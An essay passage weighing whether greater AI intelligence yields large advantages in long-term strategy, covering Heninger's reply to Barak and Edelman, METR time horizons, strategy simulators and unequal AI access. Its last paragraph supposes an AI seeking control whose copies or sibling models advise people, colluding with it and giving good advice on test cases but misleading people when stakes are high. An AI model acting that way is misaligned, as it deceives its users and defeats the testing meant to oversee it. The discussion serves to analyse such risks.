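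In his reply for AI Impacts, Heninger suggests another explanation, which is that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and few people are exceptional at everything. For example, people in the top 0.1 percent for a single trait average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If companies instead selected the top 0.1 percent on the sum of four independent traits, including intelligence, the people they chose would average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in each. Intelligence would still matter as much as any of the other three.

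The table also contains evidence against Barak and Edelman's interpretation. The heads of large companies scored much higher than the heads of small ones, even though decisions at large companies probably involve more people and longer horizons. Differences between Swedish men are also weak evidence about a machine that can compare a million plans.

Heninger also argues that good rules of thumb are hard to find, so more intelligence may keep helping even when detailed prediction is impossible. He thinks Barak and Edelman show that an AI's advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

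### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman's essay also relies on premises about AI as it was in 2022, and some are now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now routinely use it to train language models to solve mathematical problems, write software and work as agents.

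They had given a good reason to expect trouble. If every step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, a system learning a long task will rarely succeed and will get almost no useful feedback. With a 5 percent risk at each step, only 0.6 percent of attempts at a 100-step task succeed. But a modern language model already knows a lot before it starts learning the task. If its risk is 0.5 percent per step, 61 percent of its attempts succeed, which gives it plenty to learn from. The same problem returns at 1,000 steps, where only 0.7 percent succeed.

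The evaluation organisation METR has found that the "time horizons" of AI models are growing rapidly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

This progress is strong evidence against the idea that useful AI will be limited to short tasks. It is weaker evidence against the argument about diminishing returns, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. Barak and Edelman would call even a week-long programming project a short-term goal. A task that takes a person a week also differs from a plan that unfolds over three years while a regulator reacts to it.

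Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. A simulator that graded ten-year plans in minutes would turn a long-term goal into a short-term one, and companies could train AI on strategy as they do on programming. But the AI would learn to do well in the simulator, and its plans might still fail in practice. Ataraxos's rating collapsed when its search exploited a simulated opponent too freely, even though its simulator reproduced the rules of the game exactly.

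Pairing a person with a strong AI may also fail to improve the results. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once engines became strong enough to make the people unnecessary. Similarly, in the Kickstarter study, combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67.

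People can also trust AI when they shouldn't. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a business case that was beyond the model's abilities. They finished faster, and evaluators rated their written recommendations more highly. People with AI advisers may therefore do worse than AI alone at some tasks, and worse than unaided people at others. Barak and Edelman's comparison is still the right one, but its result depends on whether people know when to take the AI's advice.

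### Simulators for generals, companies and campaigns

People are already acquiring simulators of their own. Payne says that defence ministries and intelligence agencies around the world are exploring AI for planning and crisis decisions. Language models make war games easy to repeat, and his 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

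But a general who practised against these models would get a distorted view of human opponents. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. The Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by withdrawing its missiles, an outcome that a planner relying on Payne's models would never have seen in its simulations. Payne recommends checking AI simulations against what is known about human reasoning before using them for strategy.

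Companies also use AI to search through more options, model markets in more detail and test decisions before they reach senior managers, according to IADS's *AI is revolutionising strategic decision-making* (2026). Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025, when it gave an AI system named SKAI a vote on its board (*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*).

Market researchers also use language models to stand in for customers. *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim* (Ethier, 2026) describes a paper in which James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found that the models only sometimes give results close to those of human surveys. Political campaigns could do the same with voters, and the model of European opinion described earlier, which is small enough to run on a laptop, suggests that even a small campaign could afford it. However, a model that predicts current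 opinions well may be poor at predicting which message will change votes.

These tools weaken the claim that only an AI could test thousands of strategies in simulation. A regulator could simulate a company's likely bids before receiving any, and look for loopholes in its own rules. The FTC's simulations could also draw on what its commissioners have said in private.

### Unequal access to AI

Defenders will benefit less if their AI is much weaker than the planner's. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) found that language models could already generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. It predicts that the effect on any one company will depend on what its competitors do with AI. If everyone has similar models, as IADS predicts, the advantage will come from private data and acting quickly. Better models may also give one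 side an advantage if it keeps them for itself.

The earlier selection formula allows a rough comparison between the benefits of more computing power and a more accurate model. If two planners' predictions both have a correlation of 0.6 with actual results, the one that tests a million plans gains about one standard deviation more than the one that tests 1,000. If both test 1,000 plans, a planner with a correlation of 0.74 has about the same advantage over one with 0.45. A much more accurate model can therefore help as much as 1,000 times the computing power.

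The contests suggest that a small difference between models may not matter much. In the Kickstarter study, Gemini's lead over the best versions of GPT-5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can download, found projects worth 83 to 89 percent of the top-five total. But in Back Bay Battery, open models generally did much worse than the leading commercial ones. The gap a defender can tolerate seems to depend on the task.

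A large budget doesn't guarantee success. Ataraxos, a Stratego program, cost a tiny fraction of what DeepMind's weaker one did, because its developers used better methods and had a perfect simulator of the game. But when the simulator is a language model imitating a regulator, a rich company can buy more runs, use a stronger model for each one and pay for real experiments to correct the simulator's errors. A small agency might afford only the extra runs.

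Barak and Edelman's comparison also assumes that people's AI tools work for them. In a contest with an AI that was trying to take control, those tools might be copies of that AI, or models from the same developer with similar goals. Equal computing power would be little help to people if their tools gave them bad advice. They could test a tool on decisions with known outcomes, but it might give good advice on those and mislead them when the stakes were higher.
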